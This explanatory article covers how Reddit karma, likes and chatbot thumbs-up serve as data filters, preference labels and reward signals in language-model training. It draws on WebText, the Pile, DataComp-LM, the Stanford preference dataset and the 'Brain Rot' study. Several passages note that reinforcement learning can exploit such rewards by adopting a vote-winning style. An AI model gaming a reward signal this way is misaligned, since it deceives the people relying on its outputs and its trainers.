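# Upvotes and Engagement Counts as Data Filters and Preference Labels

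## What votes record and how training uses them

Upvotes, likes, shares and thumbs-up clicks are readers' reactions to text online. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use the totals as ready-made human judgments. A total can determine which web pages a model learns from, which of two answers a training set marks as better, or how much reward a model receives for an answer it has just written. Much of the appeal is that Reddit's users vote for free, while professional comparisons of answers are expensive. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in a textbook on training models from human feedback, puts a smaller contract for such comparisons at about $500,000.

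It is less clear what votes measure. Readers may upvote a comment because it is right, because they already agreed with it, or because it was at the top of the page and they read no further. In a moral argument, they may also be rewarding the commenter's performance.

### One comment and its score

In an invented example, a woman asks on Reddit, where users post, comment and vote in topic communities, whether she was wrong to report a colleague for padding his expenses. Within minutes someone replies: "Thieves like him disgust me, and anyone who makes excuses for him is no better." Hours later someone else writes: "Had anyone warned him before? If not, a word with him first might have been fairer, though you had reason to worry." By the next day the angry reply has 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, and the careful reply has 10 upvotes and 1 downvote.

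The net score is upvotes minus downvotes, so the angry reply has a score of 20 and the careful one has 9. Papers on web filtering call this number "karma". Reddit uses the same word for the running total on a user's profile, and Davis and Graham, who studied votes and emotion on the site, point out that votes therefore stay attached to the user long after they are cast. This gives users a lasting reason to write what earns upvotes.

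Most people who see the two replies don't vote on either. *Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) logged the clicks, page loads and votes of 309 volunteers on Reddit for a year, and about half of them voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions. A comment's score sums those few votes and doesn't show how many people read it without voting.

The score then feeds the ranking. Reddit's "top" order goes by net score, as a reply in the LessWrong thread *New best comment sorting system* explains. Its "best" order works differently, and Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) gives the formula. If a comment has n votes and a share p of them are upvotes, "best" estimates the lowest share of upvotes that the comment would plausibly settle at if many more people voted:

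(p + z²/2n − z·√((p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z set to 1.645, the true share has a 95% chance of being above the result. The vote counts of the two replies come from an example by the cartoonist Randall Munroe, who explained the method for Reddit. His example also included a comment with a single upvote.

| Comment | Upvotes | Downvotes | Net score | Share of upvotes | "Best" value |
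|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry reply | 40 | 20 | 20 | 67% | 0.56 |
| Careful reply | 10 | 1 | 9 | 91% | 0.68 |
| One-vote comment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.27 |

The "top" order ranks the angry reply first, while "best" uses the same votes to rank the careful one first. Anyone who builds a dataset from net scores gets the "top" order, even if voters saw the replies in a different order. This describes Reddit's method in 2009, which may have changed since. Posts, unlike comments, also lose rank as they age. According to mitodl's *Sorting*, a developers' note for a site built on Reddit's code, a post in the "hot" order needs ten times the net votes to rank level with one 12.5 hours newer, so an older post with 500 net votes ranks level with a newer one with 50.

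People pay more attention to the top of a list. Glenski and colleagues' volunteers were about four times as likely to interact with the first post as with the tenth. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 10,000 posts on Reddit's r/popular feed and compared posts that climbed with similar posts that did not. Climbing at least one place raised the rate of new comments by about 8%, and climbing at least five places raised it by about 10%. Comments also affected position, since more than 11 new comments in ten minutes raised a post's odds of climbing by about 11%. Both studies concern posts, and matching similar posts cannot rule out every hidden difference between them. Even so, the loop is clear. Votes and comments move a post up the list, where more people see it and vote on it.

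A comment's exposure is the number of people who saw it and could have voted on it, and a net score mixes exposure with approval. Exposure is even harder to reconstruct on other sites. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* describes a comment order that depends on relevance to each viewer, so two people may see different comments at the top of the same thread.

### What people mean by a vote

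Reddit officially asks users to upvote what contributes to a discussion and not to downvote something merely because they dislike it. Graham and Rodriguez (2021), in *The Sociomateriality of Rating and Ranking Devices on Social Media*, analysed over half a million comments that mention voting and found that users rarely vote, or talk about voting, in the way the platform intends. Because the sample includes only people who chose to comment on voting, it may overstate how often other users depart from the etiquette.

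In an experiment reported in *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*, Lu (2026) showed 180 people a Reddit-style page with a parent's question about a family conflict and one reply, which 147 of them upvoted. Asked why, 56 said they agreed with the advice, 47 that it was valuable and 39 that they liked it. Only one wanted to make the reply more visible, which is the effect an upvote has on ranking. The 47 who found the advice valuable, about a third of the upvoters, gave a reason close to the official rule. One upvoter called the advice "comforting but not that helpful". The study used a single scenario on a mock page, and participants could pick only one reason even if several applied, so the proportions will not carry over to every community. Upvotes elsewhere probably also reflect a mix of reasons.

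Lu also tested adding an opening line of praise to the reply ("I think you're a great parent"). The praise made the adviser seem warmer but made no significant difference to whether readers thought the advice would solve the problem. In Lu's earlier analysis of 6,621 real advice comments, similar praise was associated with higher scores, so scores seem to partly reflect warmth.

A vote also doesn't prove that the voter read anything. Volunteers in a study by Glenski and colleagues voted on 41,540 posts, and they rated 73% of them without first opening the content or the comments. The problem is smaller for comments, because their text is already visible, though a voter may still not know the article being debated. Some people also follow existing votes, which is known as herding, and experimenters have induced this by adding artificial ratings.

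A share or a reply can express scorn as easily as praise, so an engagement count, which totals such reactions, measures how much people reacted and only sometimes how much they approved. Sites also differ in whether they penalize downvoting. In 2009, Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, deducted some of a voter's own reputation for each downvote, while Reddit had no such penalty, so a score of −2 was a worse sign on Stack Overflow.

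A thumbs-up in a chatbot records one user's private judgment of one answer, not a crowd's, and the user may not vote at all. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot and found it on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, often where users were ending a conversation warmly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a commercial chatbot, reports the same pattern for thumbs-up clicks. Its users also tended not to click when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, but to click on the final, concrete answer. This bias is a problem for moral advice, which can depend on clarifying questions such as "Had anyone warned him before?"

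### Three uses in training

The crudest use is the vote filter, which keeps or drops text according to its score. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues built WebText, the dataset for the model GPT-2, from pages linked on Reddit. They required each link to have at least 3 karma as a sign that other users found it "interesting, educational, or just funny". This kind of filter treats all scores at or above the minimum the same. If the same threshold were applied to comments, both replies about the expenses would pass. A comment with three upvotes and no downvotes would also pass, but one with 40 upvotes and 38 downvotes would fail because its net score is 2.

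Votes can also supply preference labels. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label that marks one as better. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset takes such pairs from Reddit threads. If net scores determine the label, the angry reply (20) is marked as better than the careful reply (9). Lambert stresses that the "chosen" response need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative. The label also usually leaves out the difference in scores, so a pair scored 20 and 9 is used the same way in training as one scored 900 and 9.

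Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training starts from whatever numbers the model happens to give and changes its internal weights so as to shrink a penalty, the loss. For one pair the usual loss is

log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

where r_good is the number for the response labelled better, r_bad the number for the other, and log the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model at first gives the careful reply 1.2 and the angry reply 0.2. The label calls the angry reply better, so r_bad − r_good is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, and the loss is log(1 + 2.718), or about 1.31. Training therefore pushes the angry reply's number up and the careful reply's down. If the two numbers meet, the loss is 0.69; if they change places, it falls to 0.31.

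The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model of paired contests, in which the chance that the "good" response wins is 1/(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)). In the example, that chance rises from 27% to 73%. The calculation is the same whether or not the label was deserved. Over many thousands of pairs, the reward model learns whichever features of text are associated with winning, and it then gives high scores to those features in responses no voter has seen.

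Some developers train on yes/no labels instead of pairs. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) labelled a Reddit comment "rewarding" if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. The careful reply, with its score of 9, would count as rewarding under a comment that scored 20 but unrewarding under one that scored 30. Using only text and conversational context, their reward model gave a rewarding comment a higher number than an unrewarding one about three times in four. Han and colleagues labelled each chatbot message by whether it had received a Love reaction, so messages without one counted as negative examples. Because Love reactions were rare, they raised the share of positive examples to 10% of the training data.

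Either kind of reward model can then drive reinforcement learning. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Developers can mix several rewards. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried the Love reward at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025. *CharacterFlywheel* used its click-based models only as additional scores when ranking candidate responses, because its developers judged them too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

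Flaws in the vote signal matter more in reinforcement learning than in vote filtering or preference labeling, which sort text that people have already written. Reinforcement learning searches for new text that scores well, so if votes happen to correlate with a style, the model can learn to use that style to raise its score.

### Moral display and careful judgment

The angry reply is an example of moral display, which is talk about right and wrong shaped to win an audience's approval. The careful reply is an example of careful judgment, which means weighing the facts and the other side's arguments and being only as certain as they allow.

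In *Moral Grandstanding* (2016), the philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke define a grandstander as someone who contributes to public moral talk because she wants others to think she is morally respectable. Since the definition depends on her motive, her claim may still be true and her anger justified.

For the same reason, text alone cannot reveal grandstanding. The person who wrote the angry reply may want applause, or may have lost a job to someone else's fraud, and the words would be the same. A measured tone is also weak evidence of sincerity, because a writer can adopt one to please an audience that admires balance. Researchers therefore have to use proxies. To measure display, they can count moral-emotional words such as "disgraceful", which express both a judgment and a feeling. To measure careful judgment, they can look for stated conditions, questions about missing facts,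 or a fair account of the opposing view. One comment can show both sets of features, as when someone considers the colleague's side and then condemns him in strong terms.

With these proxies, researchers can use data to test the worry about training on votes. They can compare comments in the same thread with equal exposure and check whether a vote filter is more likely to keep moral display than careful judgment, or whether moral display is more likely to be labelled better in a preference pair. Comparing comments within a thread holds the topic and most of the audience fixed. Across threads, a difference in votes between an angry political community and a quiet gardening one might only reflect that the political one has more members.

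Equal exposure is the harder condition to verify because public data seldom include how many people saw a comment, so researchers must estimate it from posting time and position. The two replies about the expenses do not meet this condition. The angry reply arrived first and drew 60 votes, while the careful reply drew 11. If the careful reply had kept its 91% upvote share over 60 votes, which is a generous assumption from so few votes, its net score would have been about 49 and the preference label would have favored it.

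## Filtering web text by votes and engagement

Radford and colleagues built WebText, the training data for GPT-2, by selecting web pages based on Reddit votes on links to them, not votes on comments. They wanted varied text, but too many pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive and the obvious source, were unintelligible, and sorting them by hand would have cost too much. Reddit users had in effect already sorted part of the web by voting.

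The developers first collected every outbound link on Reddit that had at least 3 karma, about 45 million links. Without using karma again, they extracted the text from the pages, removed duplicates and applied some cleaning rules. They also removed all Wikipedia documents, because many other datasets contain Wikipedia and the overlap could have complicated their tests. The version they trained on excluded links created after December 2017 and contained slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text.

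Those votes were for a link in a particular community. Suppose a newspaper column about expenses fraud earns 3 karma in a forum for accountants because the advice is useful, and a different column earns 3 karma in a political forum because it embarrasses the other party. Both columns enter the dataset. Neither group of voters had to judge whether the column was accurate or well argued, and many may not have opened it, like the volunteers studied by Glenski and colleagues, who rated most posts without reading them. WebText also included the linked page but not the Reddit discussion, so a comment pointing out that the column's figures were wrong would not have been in the dataset with it.

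### Copies of WebText

OpenAI published neither the corpus nor the code that made it, according to the documentation of OpenWebText2, one of its successors. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen therefore rebuilt it as OpenWebText. They kept the threshold of 3, replaced the undisclosed cleaning rules with a search for near-identical documents, and dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their copy has 8,013,769 documents.

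OpenWebText2 added newer links and languages other than English. It comes in a ready-made version with a minimum Reddit score of 3 and a raw version that includes every scraped page and data about its Reddit submission. Dataset builders can use the raw version to try other thresholds, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with WebText.

In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) made OpenWebText2 one of the 22 parts of an 825 GiB training corpus, treating net upvotes as "a proxy for outgoing link quality". One full pass over the Pile includes OpenWebText2 twice, so it makes up 10% of the training mix. The paper prints two randomly chosen extracts from it, one reporting an election result in Catalonia and the other promoting a company's planned digital currency as a cheap way to send money abroad.

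The Pile also contains a less obvious engagement filter. One of its smaller parts comes from Hacker News, a discussion site for technology and start-ups, where comments branch into trees of replies. To turn a tree into a single conversation, Gao and colleagues started from each top-level comment and at every step followed the reply that had the most replies of its own. They did this to get long conversations and did not claim that the chosen replies were better. The rule still favours replies that provoke a response, so a reply that starts an argument is more likely to be kept than one that settles the matter.

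### Extending the signal to pages nobody voted on

Reddit's users have voted on only a small part of the web. To filter the rest, developers train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognize pages that resemble a reference set. If the reference set consists of text that people upvoted, their votes indirectly influence how the classifier rates pages they never saw.

Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used vote-filtered text in two ways to train GPT-3. First, they added an enlarged WebText directly to the training mix. It made up under 4% of the available tokens (19 billion of roughly 499 billion), but they sampled it so often that it supplied 22% of the training examples. Second, they trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered Common Crawl, and used it to help cut Common Crawl from 45 TB to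 570 GB. The filtered pages supplied another 60% of the examples, so votes had some influence, direct or diluted, on 82% of the total.

The classifier gave each page a score, which the developers used to set the page's chance of being kept instead of applying a fixed cutoff. According to *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), the method draws a random number for each page and keeps the page if the number exceeds 1 minus its score. A page that scores 0.9 is kept if the number is above 0.1, while a page that scores 0.1 is kept only if it is above 0.9. Some pages unlike the reference set therefore get through, which preserves a little variety. Gao and colleagues trained a similar classifier for the Common Crawl part of the Pile, with OpenWebText2 alone as the reference set.

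A more recent classifier uses votes on answers. *DataComp-LM* (Li et al., 2024) introduced a shared test bed in which researchers train models on different datasets under the same conditions. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web documents. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses. The rest came from r/explainlikeimfive (ELI5), a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. For each question, the developers took the answer with the highest karma, or the longest of these if there was a tie. They included it only if the answer had a score of at least 5, the question had a score of at least 0, and the page had at least three comments.

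In the thread about the padded expenses, this rule would select the angry reply, which has the highest net score, provided the thread had a third comment. The careful reply would go unused rather than become an example of bad text, because the bad examples are random web documents. GPT-3's classifier likewise used ordinary web pages as counterexamples, not links that Reddit's users had voted down. Neither classifier compares popular text with unpopular text of the same kind. Each can learn only how its reference set differs from the web at large, and most of that difference is probably subject and format.

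Li and colleagues' use of fastText also limits what the classifier can detect. The tool represents a page by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, and returns the probability that the page belongs with the good examples. It needs little enough compute to run over billions of pages. It can detect that a page contains "because" or "for example", but it cannot determine whether the reason given is a good one.

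The method worked well on standard tests. Li and colleagues kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. It scored 41.0 on their core set of tests, which covers reading, factual knowledge and common sense. Keeping more pages lowered the score, to 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. Using other reference sets at the 10% cut also lowered it, to 35.7 with Wikipedia, 37.5 with a mix like GPT-3's, and only 34.7 with OpenWebText2.

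These results don't show that the votes caused this success. OpenWebText2, the reference set in which votes selected every document, came last. The winning set differs from it in too many ways to isolate the effect of votes, since half of it is synthetic and all of it consists of instructions or questions with responses. Isolating that effect would require training one classifier on the top-scoring ELI5 answers and another on randomly chosen answers to the same questions. The core tests also contain no moral questions, so a gain on them doesn't show whether the selected text contains good moral reasoning.

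Li and colleagues tried one other popularity measure, PageRank, which rates a website by the links to it from other sites. They divided their pages into fifths by this rating and trained a model on each. None of the five models did better than one trained on a random sample of the whole pool.

*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined extreme cases from a classifier built the same way. Many pages that the classifier gave a 0% chance of being high quality were well written and informative, while many it gave 100% were noise or nonsense. One likely reason is that its negative training examples came from RefinedWeb, a web corpus that had already been cleaned, so it learned to give low scores to text that looks like decent web prose. The analysis deals with outliers and gives no overall error rate, but it shows that a high score can be a poor guide to an individual page's quality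 even when the filter improves a model's average performance.

### What developers disclose

The DataComp-LM classifier remains in use. *GneissWeb* (2025), a large open corpus, applies it alongside a second classifier trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compared a classifier trained on the same combination of OpenHermes and ELI5 examples with one trained on the best-scoring part of its own data. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) lists the DataComp-LM classifier among current methods for scoring data and describes its good examples as mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, unlike the prose of books or encyclopedias.

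These are all research corpora with published methods, and much less is known about the training data of commercial models. When Li and colleagues compared models in 2024, they marked the training data of Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen-2, Mistral and several others as closed. For Mistral and Qwen-2, they couldn't state how much text the developers had used. How a public corpus was built is therefore poor evidence of how a closed one was built. The developers of a commercial model in 2026 may have used a karma-based classifier to choose its training text, or they may have dropped such classifiers years ago, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

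A dataset builder can at least avoid adding to the problem by publishing the threshold, the date the votes were counted, the communities they came from and, for a classifier, both the good examples and the counterexamples. Without the counterexamples, a reader can't tell what "high quality" was contrasted with.

### What the filters admit and exclude

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) scored documents in WebText and OpenWebText with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, and counted a document as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. It found that 2.1% of OpenWebText and 4.3% of WebText was toxic, even though OpenAI had also blocked a list of sexually explicit and offensive communities. Earlier estimates of abusive content online ranged from about 0.1% to 3%, so the vote filter had not made these corpora noticeably cleaner than the internet in general.

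Gehman and colleagues then traced where the links had been posted. At least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, or 3%, came from links shared in communities that Reddit had since banned or quarantined (put behind restricted access). WebText has no records of where its links were posted, but the two corpora overlap by about 29%. Using the shared documents, they showed that GPT-2 had trained on at least 40,000 pages posted to the quarantined r/The_Donald and 4,000 posted to the banned r/WhiteRights. These are minimum figures because the records were incomplete.

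Three karma from a white nationalist forum counted as much as three from a forum of historians. The people who vote on a community's posts are mostly its own members, so a hateful community can approve hateful links without anyone else taking part. Raising the threshold would not reliably fix this, because a large hateful community can easily give a link hundreds of votes.

At least 12% of the shared documents from news sites with reliability ratings came from sites rated low or mixed. Less reliable sites tended to have a larger share of toxic documents (a moderate correlation of −0.35).

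Toxicity scores do not measure bad moral reasoning. The detector relies heavily on individual words and is known to flag African American English too often. Gehman and colleagues reproduce a document from r/The_Donald that repeats crude insults against Melania Trump, apparently to accuse the left of tolerating misogyny when the target is conservative. The detector scored it at 0.84. If that reading is right, the passage is a moral accusation that scored as abuse because of the words it quoted, and the score is little evidence of whether the accusation is fair.

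Other text is never voted on. A local newspaper, for example, may be accurate and well written but absent from WebText because nobody on Reddit posted a link to it. Gehman and colleagues point out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and that using their votes to choose text narrows the range of people whose language a model learns.

Classifiers can carry this narrowing further. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and ran it on articles from high school newspapers across the United States, which let them compare writing in the same genre from different places. They used each school's ZIP code to find information about the surrounding area. They expected students in wealthier areas to write closer to the formal, professional prose that such a filter rates highly. The filter did favour newspapers from larger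 schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

Votes don't fully explain that result, since the rebuilt filter was trained on Wikipedia and books as well as OpenWebText. But it shows the problem with using a reference set as a general standard. A student in a poor rural district may reason about a local dispute as carefully as anyone, but the filter will still give the article a lower score if its vocabulary is less like that of the professional press.

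### The "Brain Rot" experiment

The filters above require fairly few votes. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested the effect of selecting for very high engagement. They started with a million public posts from Twitter (now X) and defined a post's popularity as the sum of its likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Their "junk" set contained posts with fewer than 30 tokens and a popularity above 500, while their control set contained posts with more than 100 tokens and a popularity of 0. Each set had about 1.22 million tokens.

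They took four finished chat models, one from the Llama 3 family and three from the Qwen family, and trained copies of each on one set, the other, or a mixture of the two. Because this kind of training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, they then briefly trained every copy, and the version that saw no tweets, on the same instruction examples. The results below are for Llama 3 8B, the model they studied most closely.

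| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Junk | Control | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with step-by-step reasoning (higher is better) | 57.2 | 72.1 | 77.2 |
| Finding and using facts in long texts (higher is better) | 71.0 | 89.7 | 93.9 |
| Risk on HH-RLHF, a set of harmful requests (lower is better) | 70.8 | 63.4 | 57.2 |
| Risk on AdvBench, another such set (lower is better) | 88.8 | 68.0 | 61.4 |
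| Psychopathy | 75.7 | 39.7 | 2.2 |
| Narcissism | 47.0 | 21.9 | 33.5 |
| Machiavellianism | 33.0 | 23.7 | 17.8 |
| Agreeableness | 64.3 | 75.3 | 75.6 |

The junk model did worse than the control model on every measure. In reasoning, it scored 14.9 points below the control model and 20 below the untouched one. Xing and colleagues found that it often answered without working through the question. The damage was also hard to undo. Even with ten times as many instruction examples, the model scored 17.3 points below the untouched model on the same reasoning test.

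The personality scores need the most caution. They reflect the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about what one would do in various situations, not a mental disorder. Training only on the control tweets, which nobody had liked or shared, raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, about half the increase from training on junk. An even mixture of junk and control tweets produced a score of 29.4, lower than control tweets alone. In Qwen3 4B, junk training lowered the score from 21.5 to 2.1.

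The reasoning results are more consistent. All three Qwen models also scored 3.9 to 6.7 points lower on reasoning after training on junk tweets than after training on control tweets. The safety results varied more. On AdvBench, Qwen2.5 7B had nearly the same risk score after training on junk tweets (44.4) as after training on control tweets (43.2).

The experiment is hard to interpret mainly because the junk tweets were both more popular and much shorter. A model trained on short texts may learn to give short answers, however popular the tweets were. Xing and colleagues therefore tested the two factors separately on Llama 3 8B. One test compared short tweets with long ones regardless of popularity, and the other compared popular tweets with unpopular ones regardless of length. The table gives the junk model's score minus the control model's in each test.

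| Measure | Length only | Popularity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with step-by-step reasoning | −10.0 | −16.6 | −14.9 |
| Finding and using facts in long texts | −16.9 | −13.7 | −18.7 |
| Risk on AdvBench | +28.6 | +6.4 | +20.8 |

Popularity alone was associated with the largest loss in reasoning, so short text cannot explain the whole effect. Length mattered far more for safety. The popularity test did not control for length, but popularity and length were only weakly correlated in the data, so length probably explains little of the 16.6-point gap. Popular tweets may still differ from ignored ones in other ways, such as subject or author. Xing and colleagues note that a poorly written post can become popular because an influential account published it.

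The choice of control also makes the effect of selection look larger than it would be in practice. Developers are more likely to choose between popular tweets and an ordinary sample than between viral one-liners and long posts that nobody liked. Xing and colleagues also compared junk (short, popular tweets) with random tweets. Llama 3 8B scored 66.8 in reasoning after random tweets and 57.2 after junk. In the same order, it scored 76.4 and 71.0 on long texts, and its AdvBench risk was 83.1 and 88.8. Much of the harm on the last two measures therefore came from training on tweets in general, and selecting for engagement and shortness together made it somewhat worse.

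After the same amount of training on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, the model scored 66.6 in reasoning, about the same as after random tweets, but it kept nearly all of its ability with long texts, scoring 90.3. Some loss of reasoning thus seems to come from this style of further training, whatever the text. The learning rate, a training setting that controls how far each example shifts the model, also matters. When Xing and colleagues cut it to a tenth, the gap between junk and control on long texts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3.

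In this setting, small amounts of junk barely lowered the reasoning score. With 20% junk and 80% control tweets, the score was 71.2, less than a point below the control. It fell to 69.3 at 50% junk and 64.1 at 80%. This is mildly reassuring for developers who train a model from scratch on a broad mix in which viral posts are rare, but less so for anyone who updates a finished model on a fresh scrape of social media.

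Xing and colleagues also tried defining junk by content, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to separate sensational or superficial tweets from thoughtful ones. Its labels matched human judgments 76% of the time. Training on the tweets it labeled junk lowered reasoning scores by 8.9 points compared with training on the thoughtful ones, and left AdvBench risk almost unchanged. Training on junk defined by engagement did more harm, but the comparison is uneven because the engagement-based definition contrasted tweets at the extremes of two scales, while GPT-4o-mini only divided tweets into two groups.

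The short, popular tweets also contained more negative sentiment and anger than the long, ignored ones, according to automatic classifiers. That fits the worry that heated posts get more engagement, but Xing and colleagues didn't separate length from popularity in this comparison, so the difference may be partly due to length. They also didn't separate moral anger from other kinds.

### Low thresholds and high cuts

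A threshold of 3 karma mostly selects for links that were posted on Reddit at all. It removes links that nobody noticed or that a community disliked, and keeps almost anything a few people approved of, for whatever reason. Who uses Reddit and what they choose to share shape the corpus more than the threshold does. If moral display attracts more votes, that advantage matters little at such a low threshold, because a careful article needs only a few approving readers to be included. The main faults of the resulting corpus are the ones Gehman and colleagues found: a narrow set of voters and no check on which communities they belong to.

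A popularity cutoff of 500 kept fewer than 3% of posts in the Twitter data, where about 43% had no engagement at all. Most posts that fail this cutoff are not bad, and many had hardly any readers. The posts that pass tend to have had a large audience and given it a reason to react. A strict cutoff can also turn a small average advantage for one style into a large one among the posts that remain.

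Since this popularity count includes hostile reactions, a post with 50 likes and 460 furious replies would also pass the filter. The same can happen with votes if a developer adds downvotes to upvotes instead of subtracting them. The angry reply about the expenses has 60 votes in total and the careful one has 11. A minimum of 50 would keep only the angry reply, and only because its 20 downvotes are included in the total.

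## Building preference pairs from upvoted answers

A vote filter can keep both replies about the padded expenses, but a preference pair has to mark one of them as better. Developers choose which communities to use, which answers to compare, and how large the difference in votes must be. These choices can reverse a label or remove the pair.

### Choosing the communities

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 communities. Both comments in a pair reply directly to the same post. According to the dataset's documentation page, *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for communities with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and value replies for being helpful. They also wanted answers with some objective basis, so r/askscience qualified but a community for sharing personal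 experiences did not.

The pairs are spread unevenly across communities. Two cooking communities supply 98,014 pairs, a quarter of the total, while r/AskDocs, where people ask medical questions, supplies 7,219. Another 23,287 pairs come from r/legaladvice and 41,646 from r/changemyview, where users post an opinion and others try to change their mind. A model trained on the whole dataset therefore learns mostly what cooks, engineers and debaters upvote.

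In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) took preference pairs from Reddit communities that they believed had the best data, including r/changemyview, r/relationship_advice and r/philosophy. They left out r/AmItheAsshole, where users decide who was in the wrong in a personal conflict, only because it overlapped with a set of moral questions they wanted to use later.

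Few developers have compared sites directly. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), working with Alibaba's Qwen team, did so in *WorldPM*. They took 800,000 pairs each from Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set and tested how often it preferred the answer marked as better, where guessing would score 50%.

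| Source of the votes | Choices by chatbot users | Correct versus incorrect answers | RewardBench, a mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

Stack Exchange did better than the other two sites on every test. The comparison doesn't show why, since the sites differ in moderation, voters and the kind of answer people write. Wang and colleagues also paired random answers with different net scores, so selecting Reddit comments more carefully might have narrowed the gap.

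The last row is surprising because a model trained on votes on mathematics answers predicted chatbot users' choices almost as well as one trained on votes on every subject. Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences carry over between topics, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that a model trained on cooking votes will predict votes about cars poorly. Both may be right, because predicting which comment a particular community will upvote is a different task from recognizing a generally better answer, but neither result concerns moral questions.

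### Which comments to compare

An early comment has more time to collect votes than a late one, and that extra exposure could explain a higher score. SHP therefore includes a pair of comments only if the later one has the higher score, and it labels that one as better.

The documentation contradicts itself here. Its introduction gives the rule as above and defines the time difference in each pair as the number of seconds by which the preferred comment followed the other. But its list of selection criteria reverses the order, requiring the preferred comment to have been written "no later than" the other. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which used the dataset, agrees with the introduction that the preferred comment has more votes and has not been visible for longer. The criterion in the list is probably a mistake. Every pair includes both posting times,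 so anyone who downloads the data can check.

A thread with four comments shows why the difference matters. The first comment appears at 9:00 and ends with a score of 120, the second at 9:05 with 40, the third at 11:00 with 65, and the fourth at 15:00 with 130. They form six possible pairs.

| Comments | Scores | Label under the timing rule | Higher score divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 and 9:05 | 120 and 40 | None | 3.0 |
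| 9:00 and 11:00 | 120 and 65 | None | 1.8 |
| 9:00 and 15:00 | 120 and 130 | 15:00 is better | 1.1 |
| 9:05 and 11:00 | 40 and 65 | 11:00 is better | 1.6 |
| 9:05 and 15:00 | 40 and 130 | 15:00 is better | 3.3 |
| 11:00 and 15:00 | 65 and 130 | 15:00 is better | 2.0 |

Four of the six pairs survive. If a developer followed the faulty criterion instead, only the other two would.

As a side effect of the rule, the 9:00 comment appears in only one surviving pair, as the loser, even though it has the second-highest score in the thread. The rule prevents the first comment in any thread from ever winning and the last from ever losing. If people who arrive late tend to write differently, perhaps at greater length because they have read the earlier answers, a reward model could learn to favour that difference even when it doesn't improve the answer.

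The rule produces no label for the expenses thread because the angry reply was posted earlier. That is better than labeling the angry reply as preferred, but the careful reply isn't labeled as preferred either. The rule also doesn't guarantee equal exposure in the pairs it keeps, since more readers can still see the later comment.

SHP also requires the post to have a score of at least 10 and each comment a score of at least 2. Reddit starts every comment at 1, so even the "worse" comment in a pair has more upvotes than downvotes from readers. A model trained on SHP therefore learns to distinguish liked comments from better-liked ones, without any examples of comments that readers rejected. A larger successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange data and includes answers with negative scores from that site, on the theory that voters there downvote answers more for mistakes than for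 abuse.

The number of pairs taken from each thread also needs a limit. Ten comments make 45 possible pairs, but 50 make 1,225, so pairs from a few popular threads could outnumber all the others. Ethayarajh and colleagues collected at most 50 comments per post and suggest using only a few pairs from each post. They also kept all pairs from the same post together in either the training or the test data. Otherwise a model could do well on the test by memorizing which comments won in training.

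### Score gaps and ties

The 15:00 comment outscored the 9:00 comment by 130 to 120. A gap of ten votes out of 250 is weak evidence, so a developer may want to require a larger one. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest looking at the ratio of the scores. Requiring the winner to have at least twice the loser's score would keep two of the four remaining pairs in the example.

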